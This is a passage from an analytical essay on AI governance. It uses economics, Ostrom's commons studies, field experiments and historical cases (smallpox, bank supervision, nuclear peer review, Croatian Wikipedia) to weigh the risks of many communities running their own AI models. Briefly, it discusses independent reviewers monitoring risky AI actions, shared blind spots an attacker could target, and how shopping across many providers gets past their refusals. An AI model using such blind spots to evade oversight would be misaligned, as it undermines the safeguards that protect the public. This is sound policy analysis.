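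That is encouraging as long as everyone cares about the outcome roughly equally. In Varian's model, adding more identical people doesn't make a weakest-link system less reliable. But if people differ, the person with the least to gain from each unit of effort determines the system's reliability, and a larger group will probably include someone who cares less.

Suppose a thousand towns hold the same secret weights, and a thief tries whichever town has the fewest locks. Each lock costs 1 coin and halves his chance of success. 999 of the towns value secrecy at 1,000 coins, so each would buy nine locks, because the ninth is worth nearly 2 coins to it and a tenth would be worth slightly less than 1. Nine locks would leave the thief one chance in 512. But the remaining town values secrecy at only 10 coins and stops at three locks, so the thief goes there and has one chance in eight. The other 999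 towns gain nothing from their extra six locks, so they have no reason to buy them.

A town may care too little about preventing a catastrophe even if its residents are decent people, because it counts mainly the harm to itself and most of the victims would live elsewhere. This puts it at a disadvantage against a determined attacker. When Varian adds an attacker to the model, the result depends on which side has the higher ratio of benefits to costs. If the defender does, the attacker gives up. If the attacker does, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

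Minimum standards are the usual remedy for a weak link. Varian shows that making one party compensate the others after every failure isn't enough, because people who expect full compensation have no reason to be careful, and a weakest-link system needs everyone to be careful. A negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care, and anyone who fell below it pays for the damage. But no town could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so for catastrophic risks someone would have to check beforehand that everyone meets the standard.

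Preventing misuse of AI also depends less on the least careful town than keeping the weights secret does. A criminal who has stolen a model still needs materials, equipment and time, so careful DNA suppliers can partly make up for a careless town. How much the least careful town matters therefore depends on how good these later defences are. Economists call such cases "weaker-link" problems. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that they allow agreements that benefit everyone and that the parties have reason to keep without outside enforcement.

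### The arithmetic of many holders

Each holder of dangerous weights has some chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, whether by accident, theft or misuse. If there are *N* holders with the same *p* and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which rises with *N*. The same formula appears in the unilateralist's curse.

| Number of holders | Annual chance of catastrophe if each has a 0.1% chance of causing one | Chance each would need for the total to stay at 0.1% |
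|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0001% |

The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure, and the comparison matters more. If a thousand towns replace the five companies that now hold dangerous weights, the total risk rises unless each town is about 200 times less likely to cause a catastrophe than each company was.

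The number of holders has a very different effect if each failure harms only the place where it happens. Replacing one shared system with a separate one for each of *N* towns, as in Civic AI's argument about the blast radius, leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance, which measures how far results spread around the average, by *N*. If *L* is the loss when everything fails and *p* is the chance that a given system fails, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*L*² for the single system and *p*(1 − *p*)*L*²/*N* for the separate ones. With a thousand towns and a 0.1 per cent annual chance that each system fails, the chance of losing more than ten towns in the same year drops from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred million.

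Ostrom and colleagues argued that running many local regimes side by side doesn't make a mistake any less likely for a particular fishery or forest, but greatly reduces the chance of disaster for all the fisheries or forests in a region. The argument holds for a faulty flood map, which mainly harms the community that relies on it, but not for a pathogen, which can spread to other communities.

The probabilities also favour having many overseers over having many holders. Suppose three independent reviewers examine every risky action and any one of them can stop it. If each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous actions, all three miss only 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But reviewers also block some harmless actions. If each wrongly blocks 5 per cent of these, together they block about 14 per cent. The same multiplication supports Civic AI's argument about capture. If someone must take over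 three independent holders to control everyone's AI, and has a 10 per cent chance with each, they succeed once in a thousand attempts.

Suppose 50 companies or communities each run a dangerous model, and each independently refuses a dangerous request 99 per cent of the time. Each is much more reliable than a reviewer who misses one in ten. But a person who wants help has to get past every reviewer, whereas he can ask all 50 providers and needs only one to agree. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent.

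The two arrangements can be combined. If each of the 50 providers used three independent reviewers like those above, the chance that at least one provider granted the request would fall to about 5 per cent. The providers could lower it further by warning one another about suspicious users. A single company can ban a user after his first suspicious request, whereas 50 separate providers may each treat him as a new customer. Shared warnings would give the providers some of the single company's advantage without merging them, if they could agree on what counts as suspicious and protect innocent people from being banned everywhere at once.

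### When failures have a common cause

All these figures assume that failures are independent. Community models built from the same base model would probably share some of its faults, and even a small overlap can undo most of the benefit of extra reviewers.

Three reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions will together miss 0.1 per cent if their mistakes are independent. If a tenth of each reviewer's misses instead come from a blind spot that all three share, and the rest remain independent, together they miss about 1.1 per cent, roughly ten times as many. If all their misses come from the shared blind spot, they miss 10 per cent, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. An attacker who knows about the blind spot will aim for it, so he may succeed much more often than these averages suggest.

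Shared causes also weaken the argument about containing failures. The correlation between two failures, *ρ*, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each of *N* towns loses *L*/*N* with probability *p*, and every pair of towns has the same correlation, the variance of the total loss is *p*(1 − *p*)*L*²[1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*ρ*]. Spreading the risk across a thousand towns reduces the variance by a factor of a thousand if failures are unrelated, but only by a factor of about ten if the correlation is 0.1. Adding more towns hardly reduces it further, because the shared part of the risk doesn't depend on the number of towns.

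Similarity, however, makes the 50 providers safer. If they all used the same filter and always refused the same requests, asking all of them would be no better than asking one, and the chance of success would fall from 39 per cent to 1 per cent. Likewise, if the thousand holders in the table could only fail together, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The hope in Civic AI that diverse models will resist a common attack is reasonable for local services, where the main fear is that they all fail at once. For abilities so dangerous that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, communities would be safer if they all used the best available safeguard and differed only in the reviewers who check it. The drawback is that any way around this safeguard would work everywhere.

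### What the formulas leave out

The comparisons above mostly hold *p* fixed while *N* changes, but a plan for community-run models would change both. A smaller model may know less biology, and a town that watches its model closely may catch misuse that a large company would overlook. But towns usually have less money for security, and competition may push everyone to take more risks. Overall, the risk could rise or fall. A modest improvement in each town's safety would not make up for a thousandfold increase in the number of holders, but a very large improvement could.

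Not every new model counts as another holder in the formula. A town that downloads weights that are already public adds very little to the risk, and a model too weak to help with a weapon adds none. Under the formula, risk rises with the number of holders only when each has something dangerous that it could lose.

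## What field studies show about local self-government

The risk a community adds by running its own model depends partly on how well it would monitor that model. Few communities have tried, so the best evidence comes from communities that monitor forests, wells and fishing grounds. In addition to case histories like Valencia's, researchers have compared dozens of successes with dozens of failures, and in six countries they have randomly chosen which communities would start monitoring. The results mostly support Ostrom, but local monitoring achieves less, and goes wrong in more ways, than her famous cases suggest.

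### How Ostrom chose her cases

Ostrom drew her principles mainly from institutions that had survived. Besides the Spanish canals, the successes in *Governing the Commons* include the pastures of Törbel in the Swiss Alps, village commons in Japan and irrigation societies in the Philippines. The youngest of these institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest about 1,000.

Studying only the communities that survived can mislead researchers about why they survived. Suppose a region had 100 irrigation communities in 1500, and 90 of them employed guards. Over the next few centuries, half of the 100 collapsed because of wars and floods that guards could not prevent. A researcher who visits the 50 survivors finds guards in about 45 of them and may conclude that guards kept these communities going. But about 45 of the 50 that collapsed had guards too, and the researcher may not discover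 this because a community that collapsed in 1600 probably left no record of its fines.

Ostrom also looked at failures. They included two Turkish fisheries, a groundwater basin in California, and two cases in Sri Lanka: an irrigation scheme and the beach at Mawelle, where fishers took turns using large nets but kept adding nets until there were far too many. None of the failures had more than three of the eight principles, so the list does more than describe what all villages do. Still, she had little more than a dozen cases, and she could not independently test the list on the same cases that suggested it.

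Guards and healthy fisheries could occur together even if the guards had no effect. Neighbours who trust one another may find it easy to agree on guards, and may also leave enough fish in the sea without them.

### The principles in 77 other cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, dealt with the first problem but not the second. They gathered 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and took 77 cases from the more detailed ones, mostly about forests, fisheries, irrigation and pastures. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether it met each principle, leaving a blank where the information was missing or unclear. They split three of the principles in two, so they scored eleven features. The proportions below are calculated from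 their counts.

| Feature | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Somebody monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
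| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Outside authorities accept the users' rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local bodies sit within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |
| Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

Every feature is associated with success, most strongly the use of monitors who answer to the users. Two forests in the hills of Nepal suggest why. In Jylachitti the users hired two guards, paid them with contributions from every household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and by the end of the study people were starting to take too much timber.

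The weakest link is with nesting, the only feature that misses the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. This weakens the case for local AI models under central limits, since that plan relies on nesting more than on any other principle. But nesting was scored only as present or absent, which doesn't show whether a higher body helps or merely exists, and other evidence suggests that communities suffer without help from higher bodies.

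In the Gulf of California in Mexico, fishers set up marine reserves and enforced their own catch limits. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, found that stocks rose quickly, but news of this attracted poachers from outside. The local fishers had no higher authority ready to keep the poachers out. Soon the local fishers were breaking the rules too, and the scheme failed.

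The table probably overstates support for the principles somewhat. Only 38 of the 77 cases had usable information about whom the monitors answered to, and researchers may be more likely to ask about a forest's guards when the forest is thriving. Bias among Ostrom's admirers doesn't seem to have inflated the results much, because the 31 studies that never mentioned her principles supported them slightly more than the 60 that did (3.97 against 3.60 on a five-point scale). The harshest critics had mostly written about theory rather than particular places.

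Causation is harder to establish. Agrawal and Chhatre, whose study is among the 91, examined 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without. They concluded that villagers hired guards when their forest was already in poor condition. If a forest's condition can affect whether villagers hire guards, many of the successes that researchers credit to monitoring could equally be due to a healthy forest and a well-organised village.

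Cox and colleagues also report that communities tend to manage a resource less well once they are closely tied to outside markets, perhaps because they then depend less on the resource. They did not examine any system larger than a community and were unsure whether the principles apply at larger scales. Their evidence therefore makes the principles a useful guide to how a town can control its own affairs, but offers almost no guidance on a global risk.

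A town can't treat the principles as a checklist, either, because some matter more for some resources than for others. Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, looked for combinations of principles associated with social and ecological success in 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. Rules that suited local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions, mattered everywhere. Clear rules about membership mattered more for highly mobile resources, such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for stationary ones, such as forests. If that pattern extends to AI at all, a model file that anyone can copy across the world in an afternoon would count as highly mobile, so deciding who may have it would matter more than monitoring it afterwards.

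### Monitoring assigned at random

The direct way to test whether monitoring causes success is to introduce it in randomly chosen places and compare them with the others. Trust between neighbours, the value of the forest and everything else should then be about the same, on average, in both groups. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, reports six such experiments, designed to be as similar as possible.

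| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with new monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Felling by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Felling by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
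| Uganda | Forest | Felling by residents | 60 | 50 |

In each place, charities or government bodies trained local people to measure the resource and paid them to report on it for about a year. The monitors' findings went to their neighbours through posters, leaflets or meetings. The researchers then took physical measurements, such as the electricity that well pumps used, the pollutants in the water and tree loss visible from satellites, and also interviewed residents.

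Across the six countries, monitoring reduced use of the resource and left people better informed and more satisfied, all by what Slough and colleagues call "modest amounts". The effects were largest where overuse was worst, according to Purohit's brief on the experiments, *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*. People's sense of duty towards the resource did not change consistently, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru.

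Outsiders were able to start community monitoring, which is encouraging for community-run AI because its advocates would also have to introduce it in towns that had never asked for it. In five of the six countries, at least 80 per cent of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter of the year. Brazil was the exception, although the trial there had been carefully prepared. According to *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, communities were less likely to take up monitoring when their leaders or members found it hard to coordinate, or when they faced physical barriers. Groundwater is also hard to observe, and some measuring devices did not work in every village.

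The average over six countries can hide the result in Uganda, where apparently nothing improved. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) describes the Ugandan trial in detail. It was close to an ideal test of a single principle, monitoring by residents, because the 110 villages already met most of the others at least partly. They had clear forest boundaries, rules they had negotiated with the National Forest Authority, graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, but they lacked monitors of their own. Officials and other outsiders did most of the patrolling, and only 8 per cent of villages said residents volunteered for it.

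In each village with the new scheme, six residents walked set paths into the forest every month and counted felled trees, cut branches, grazing animals and signs of charcoal burning. They presented the results at a village meeting. The scheme ran well. By the end, 74 per cent of households in these villages said that somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28 per cent in the other villages, and attendance at forest meetings was 12 percentage points higher.

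But people used the forest about as much as before. The estimated effect on an overall index of forest use was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and statistically indistinguishable from zero. An effect of a tenth would move a village from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The satellite images suggest that some of the felling moved elsewhere. In the areas that the monitors walked, 0.2 per cent of the forest disappeared, compared with 0.4 per cent in the matching areas of the other villages. That saved about 450 square metres per village, roughly the area of a basketball court, and the result was only marginally significant. In areas that the monitors rarely or never visited, including forest next to neighbouring villages, the villages with monitors lost an estimated 12,600 square metres more than the others.

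Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively attribute at least part of this to displacement, with people who feared punishment cutting their wood where nobody was counting. Displacement can hardly explain all of it, because only 450 square metres of felling stopped in the monitored area, while 12,600 square metres were added elsewhere. Either the monitoring also encouraged felling in some other way or chance exaggerated one of the two figures. An evaluation of only the monitored paths would have reported a success.

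A longer programme in Namibia had similarly disappointing results. Organisers spent four years helping communities, also chosen at random, manage their cattle and shared grazing land. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) reports that the programme brought large and lasting improvements in eight of thirteen measures of how people behaved and worked together. But the land, the cattle and household incomes either did not improve or got worse, possibly because the communities couldn't control grazing by herds from outside the programme.

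These experiments make it hard to argue that a community will protect something just because somebody has organised its members to monitor it. They don't refute Ostrom, who never believed that one principle or one year was enough.

### Which police services worked better on a small scale

In their research on American police forces, the Ostroms examined whether a small body provides a service better than a large one, which studies of fisheries and forests can't settle. The reformers who wanted one government for each metropolitan area also wanted to merge small suburban forces into large city departments, because they assumed larger departments would be more professional.

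In Indianapolis, Ostrom and her students paired three independent suburbs with neighbourhoods just across the city line. The people and houses were similar on both sides, but each suburb had its own small police force, while the city department served the neighbourhoods. When the researchers surveyed residents, fewer people in the suburbs said they had been victims of crime. More of those victims had called the police, and they reported that officers arrived sooner and did more to follow up. A study in Chicago compared two poor, mostly Black towns with similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Residents of the towns reported service about as good or better, although the city spent many times as much on policing.

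The small forces did well at patrolling and answering calls, where it helps to know the streets and the people. A force of twenty officers can't keep a crime laboratory busy, or run an academy for the one or two recruits it hires a year, so small forces generally got these services from a county, a state or a larger neighbour. When the team extended the research to 80 metropolitan areas, it found very little of the duplication that reformers had complained about. In the most efficient areas, many patrol forces shared a few laboratories and radio networks.

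Ostrom could not assign police forces at random, so the residents of an independent suburb may differ from people across the road in ways that a survey doesn't measure. The researchers also measured everyday policing, and a survey about burglaries and response times would be of little use in judging how well a small force would handle a rare disaster or a gang operating across the region.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

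Local monitors can also be the problem. Volunteers write Wikipedia in more than 300 languages, and each edition largely governs itself. Its editors make the rules and choose administrators, who can delete pages, lock them and block other users. Every edit stays on public record, which probably makes monitoring easier than in most systems, but monitoring failed in the Croatian edition for about a decade.

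Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, found that the takeover lasted from at least 2011 to 2020. A small group of administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation, including articles that played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. Editors who objected had their changes reversed and their accounts blocked.

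The record of edits didn't help, because the people who could act on it were the ones abusing their power. An editor could prove that an administrator had removed a well-sourced sentence, but the only local people to complain to were that administrator's friends. Dissenters could leave for another edition, such as the Serbo-Croatian one, which speakers of Croatian can read, but each departure made it easier for the group to win the next vote.

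Serbian Wikipedia was similar in age and size to the Croatian edition, served a country with its own bitter arguments about the past, and faced similar pressure from nationalists, but it largely escaped capture. From interviews with people in both communities, Kharazian and colleagues concluded that the Croatian edition was open to capture because it was an attractive target, its early administrators admitted few newcomers to their ranks, and it ran more on personal relationships than on formal rules. Bri and Bayer (2024), who reviewed the research for Wikipedia's community newspaper, pointed to the lack of rules constraining administrators. A comparison of two editions can't prove which of these factors mattered most, but the explanation fits what happened.

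The wider Wikimedia movement, which had a strong tradition of leaving each edition to its own editors, was slow to respond. Croatian newspapers were writing about the bias by 2013, when the education minister advised students not to rely on the site, and editors complained on Wikimedia's central discussion pages. The wider community banned one of the leading administrators from all Wikimedia projects only in late 2020, and other administrators then lost their powers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the servers, published an outside expert's critical review in 2021.

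Ostrom's seventh principle is that outside authorities should respect a community's right to make its own rules. That respect protected the farmers of Valencia from interference, but it also protected the people who had taken over Croatian Wikipedia. In both cases, a larger body could have intervened. A community that runs an AI model would need the same protection, along with agreed grounds on which outsiders may override its administrators, such as when they ban critics or refuse an audit. Without those grounds, the larger body would have to choose between interfering in everything and letting problems continue, as they did for nine years at Croatian Wikipedia.

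The takeover also shows that a study's findings can depend on when it is done. Somebody who checked Croatian Wikipedia against Ostrom's list in its early years would have found elected monitors, a public record and a higher level of governance that respected local autonomy. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and Kellner, 2024) calls for more study of how polycentric systems change over long periods. The field experiments can't fill that gap because most of them lasted about a year.

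### Watching an AI model

A clinic that uses its own model to translate patients' instructions has several of the features associated with success in field studies. Most importantly, it can appoint a reviewer who is accountable to the patients. If the pattern in Cox and colleagues' cases applies here, the clinic should trust its own reviewer more than one the supplier pays.

The clinic should also expect to pay whoever reviews the model's logs. The new monitors in Uganda and elsewhere were trained, equipped and paid, and it would be optimistic to expect volunteers to read logs every month. A model's mistakes are also harder to see than a tree stump. A wrong dose in a fluent sentence looks just like the right one, so the clinic's task is more like measuring groundwater in Brazil. Somebody would have to supply tests that an ordinary nurse could run and understand.

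A clinic can check its model's translations, but it can't find out whether an update to the base model has made it better at biology that could help an attacker. Suburban police forces that can't run their own crime laboratories use shared ones, and a similar arrangement might work for AI. A laboratory that served hundreds of communities could do those tests and train local reviewers. The communities would all depend on it, so they would need a way to check its work.

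The freedom to leave a community-run model protects its users but gives them less reason to maintain it. Tang and Green want people to be able to abandon a kami and take their data with them, and the Croatian editors' experience shows why that is appealing. But people look after a resource better when they depend on it. If everyone in a town can switch to a commercial chatbot in five minutes, few will give up their evenings to check and correct the town's own model.

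The field evidence is much less reassuring about deliberate misuse. A Ugandan villager who didn't want his neighbours to see him felling trees had to walk to another part of the forest, but someone who wants to hide his questions about pathogens only has to open a different model. The town's logs would then show no sign of misuse, much as the forest along monitored paths in Uganda looked better than the forest around it.

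The experiments also measured averages, which are a good measure for forests but not for guarding dangerous weights, where security depends on the least careful community. If a thousand communities held such weights and kept watch as reliably as those in the better trials, as many as 200 could have nobody watching in any given quarter.

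## How polycentric systems handle harm that crosses borders

A town that guarded dangerous model weights badly could harm people on another continent, whereas the damage from a badly guarded village forest is mostly local. The closest precedents are greenhouse gases, smallpox, bad mortgages, nuclear accidents and online fraud. In each case, one authority's carelessness hurt people who lived under another, and several authorities had to deal with the result.

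### Cutting emissions without a world authority

Climate change is a global free-rider problem, since a country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) still expected many people to act without a world authority to force them.

One of her reasons was that cutting emissions often has local benefits. A family that insulates its house spends less on heating, and a city with less traffic has cleaner air. When Oberlin College in Ohio gave students feedback on their electricity use, along with education and incentives, they used 32 per cent less. Ostrom's earlier paper for the World Bank, *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), cited an estimate that families could cut their emissions by around 30 per cent through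 better insulation and more efficient cars. A treaty would need these families, firms and cities to change their behaviour, so she saw no reason for them to wait for one.

Ostrom acknowledged that polycentric efforts to cut emissions could go wrong. A factory might move from Europe to a country with weaker rules and emit as much as before. Protecting one forest could raise timber prices and encourage people elsewhere to cut down another. A cleaner technology might meet the rules in too few places to be worth selling. Many governments and firms could let others cut emissions while their own grew.

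The remaining problems concerned monitoring. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, companies in poorer countries could earn credits for reducing emissions and sell the credits to companies in richer ones. Consultants had to certify the reductions. Ostrom cited a study of 93 randomly chosen projects in which most of the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked and spent only a few hours on each case. Almost 30 per cent of the credits came from destroying a single by-product of refrigerant manufacture. The manufacturers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, and some appear to have made the by-product in order to earn credits for destroying it.

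Her evidence that local efforts were together reducing emissions was weaker than her list of problems. She credited the European Union's emissions trading scheme with substantial reductions, citing a 2 per cent fall in carbon dioxide between 1990 and 2005, but trading began only in 2005. Her figure for London, a 20 per cent fall after the city began charging drivers, came from a Wikipedia article.

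Later studies gave better measurements. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices*, estimated that the scheme prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the total. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that it had pushed production abroad. However, carbon prices were low in those years and many factories received free permits, so few had much reason to leave.

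Economists measure displacement by dividing the rise in emissions elsewhere by the fall at home. If a law cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and other countries emit 20 tonnes more as a result, the displacement rate is 20 per cent and global emissions fall by 80 tonnes. At 100 per cent, the law does not reduce global emissions. The rate depends heavily on how cheaply the activity can move. A cement works is expensive to rebuild elsewhere, but power generation can shift more cheaply to another state because electricity can be sent back by wire.

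After ten north-eastern American states capped emissions from their power stations, some electricity generation moved to neighbouring states. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy*, found that coal plants in the capped states generated less while gas plants in neighbouring states generated more. Gas emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as coal, so the shift cancelled only part of the emissions cut.

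Enforcement also separates these schemes from the pledges Ostrom admired. A European factory must have an independent verifier check its emissions, and pays €100 for each tonne not covered by a permit. By 2010, 1,026 American mayors had promised to cut their cities' emissions by at least 5 per cent from 1990 levels, but nobody could fine a mayor who failed. *Pledges and Progress* (Markolf, Azevedo and colleagues, 2020) found that, among the largest American cities, about two-thirds of those with targets were behind schedule.

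A city that gets only halfway to its emissions target still does some good, and its own residents breathe cleaner air. A town that pays to secure dangerous model weights gets little local benefit of that kind.

### Finding every case of smallpox

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. By 1967 the rich countries had got rid of the disease but still vaccinated their children, because any traveller might bring it back. Ten to fifteen million people caught it that year, in about thirty countries where it was still established. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to end it that same year.

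At first the WHO aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the people in those countries. William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria who was short of vaccine, instead asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each one. This stopped the outbreak, and searching for cases gradually became central to the campaign.

Local workers did most of the searching. Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988), who included leaders of the campaign, describe in *Smallpox and Its Eradication* how Indian health workers went from house to house with pictures of the rash. The first such searches in two northern states, in October 1973, found roughly 10,000 unreported cases. The WHO spread the method, tested the quality of vaccines, sent experts and published figures on each country's progress. The campaign cost roughly $300 million, of which foreign donors paid about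 a third and the affected countries paid the rest.

Some governments hid smallpox cases, and the WHO couldn't punish them. Iranian officials kept quiet about outbreaks in the early 1970s, and the disease spread to Iraq. In February 1972 a pilgrim carried it from there to Kosovo, then part of Yugoslavia, where most doctors had never seen a case. They took weeks to recognise it, and by then it had spread through hospitals. It infected 175 people and killed 35, and the government vaccinated about 18 million people to stop it.

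The WHO therefore declared a country free of smallpox only after at least two years had passed without a case and outside experts had visited to check the country's own searches for cases. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

Several features of smallpox made it much easier to eradicate. It had no animal host, and vaccination worked even a few days after exposure. Almost everyone who could pass it on had a visible rash, which a searcher could recognise from a picture. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack shows no comparable sign, so the same combination of local searches and central coordination would find much less.

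Laboratory stocks of smallpox are a closer comparison with model weights. In 1978, almost a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker died of smallpox she had caught in a University of Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory. More than seventy laboratories kept the virus in the mid-1970s. The WHO persuaded them to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by 1984 only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, officially still had it.

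The smallpox eradication campaign spread surveillance as widely as it could while keeping the virus in as few places as possible. Even so, its count missed some forgotten vials from the 1950s, which staff found in 2014 while clearing a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Copies of an AI model's weights are harder to count because a holder can hand over one and keep another.

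### Choosing a lenient supervisor

Polluters and fraudsters may move to escape a strict authority. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the United States had several federal bank supervisors, and a bank could switch between them without moving, by changing the type of licence it held. Two of the supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), were funded by fees from the firms they supervised, so each lost income when a firm left.

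Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, switched regulators in March 2007, from the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011) quotes a 2005 Countrywide briefing paper that described the OTS's supervision of parent companies as "not as intrusive as that of the Federal Reserve".

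Countrywide's move to the OTS is a clear example of shopping for a regulator, but it can't have caused the company's collapse. Countrywide had already made most of its worst loans under the supposedly stricter supervisors, and it ran short of cash only five months after it switched. Bank of America bought it in 2008. Firms that the OTS had supervised for years provide better evidence against it. IndyMac, a Californian savings bank, failed in July 2008 and cost the federal deposit insurance fund more than $10 billion. Two months earlier, an OTS official had let IndyMac count $18 million of new money as though it had arrived the previous quarter, which made the bank look healthier than it was.

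The agency that would have to pay for a failure often had to rely on another agency's inspections. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insured deposits at Washington Mutual, another large lender, but the OTS was the bank's main supervisor. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011) found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* that the OTS had limited the insurer's access to the bank and resisted its attempts to lower the bank's safety rating. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the OTS's revenue. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

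Georgia passed a tough law against predatory lending in 2002, but federal supervisors ruled the following year that it did not bind the banks they oversaw. In 2004 the Comptroller extended this exemption to similar laws in every state. These decisions kept states from imposing restrictions on these banks that could have reduced the damage. Similarly, a national AI law might prevent a town from imposing stricter conditions on a company's model than the national regulator did.

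In its 2010 reforms, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) but left several other bank supervisors in place. Its remedy was mainly to make it harder for troubled banks to change supervisors.

### Why nuclear companies inspect each other

Competition between supervisors encouraged leniency, but competitors can also have a strong reason to watch each other. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, every American nuclear company knew that one more bad accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The title of Rees's (1994) history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this predicament.

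INPO's teams, which include engineers borrowed from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work, then grade it. The reports are confidential, but the heads of the companies see one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A poor grade is embarrassing and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. The companies also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. In the worst case, they would now owe more than $100 million per reactor.

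The accident at Three Mile Island happened partly because its operators hadn't been warned about a similar incident at another plant. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which came from the same manufacturer. The operators there misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but someone noticed in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open. After the accident, INPO began to collect reports of such incidents and send the lessons to every plant.

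Embarrassment did not always work. According to Rees, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. It stayed shut for about two years. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that the management had failed, and the two most senior executives left.

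Peer inspection by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on a regulator that could close a plant, but experienced operators noticed things about each other's work that the regulator could not easily have noticed. American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The regulator also tightened its rules over this period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

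The leading AI companies resemble the nuclear companies in that one catastrophe could bring severe restrictions on all of them. A thousand towns with their own models would have less reason to watch each other, because the public might not blame the other 999 for one town's mistake. They also would not know one another's staff. INPO had a fixed list of plants, each too large to hide, whereas nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded a model.

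### Where Taiwan's scam advertisements went

Advertisements move more easily than factories or banks. After Taiwan made Meta verify its advertisers, scam advertisements moved to other countries without any action by the fraudsters, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Carrier Management. The fraudsters had usually asked Meta to show an advertisement in several countries at once, so when Taiwan's rules blocked it there, Meta's software showed it more often in the others.

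Meta's staff understood this. In a March 2025 document, they wrote that the revenue from advertisements blocked in Taiwan "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move there too. They concluded that unless Meta verified advertisers everywhere, it would be moving scams more than fighting them. The advertisements went to whichever other markets the fraudsters had chosen, so the documents do not show that the scams moved to Taiwan's neighbours in particular. Reuters did not publish a figure from which to calculate the displacement rate.

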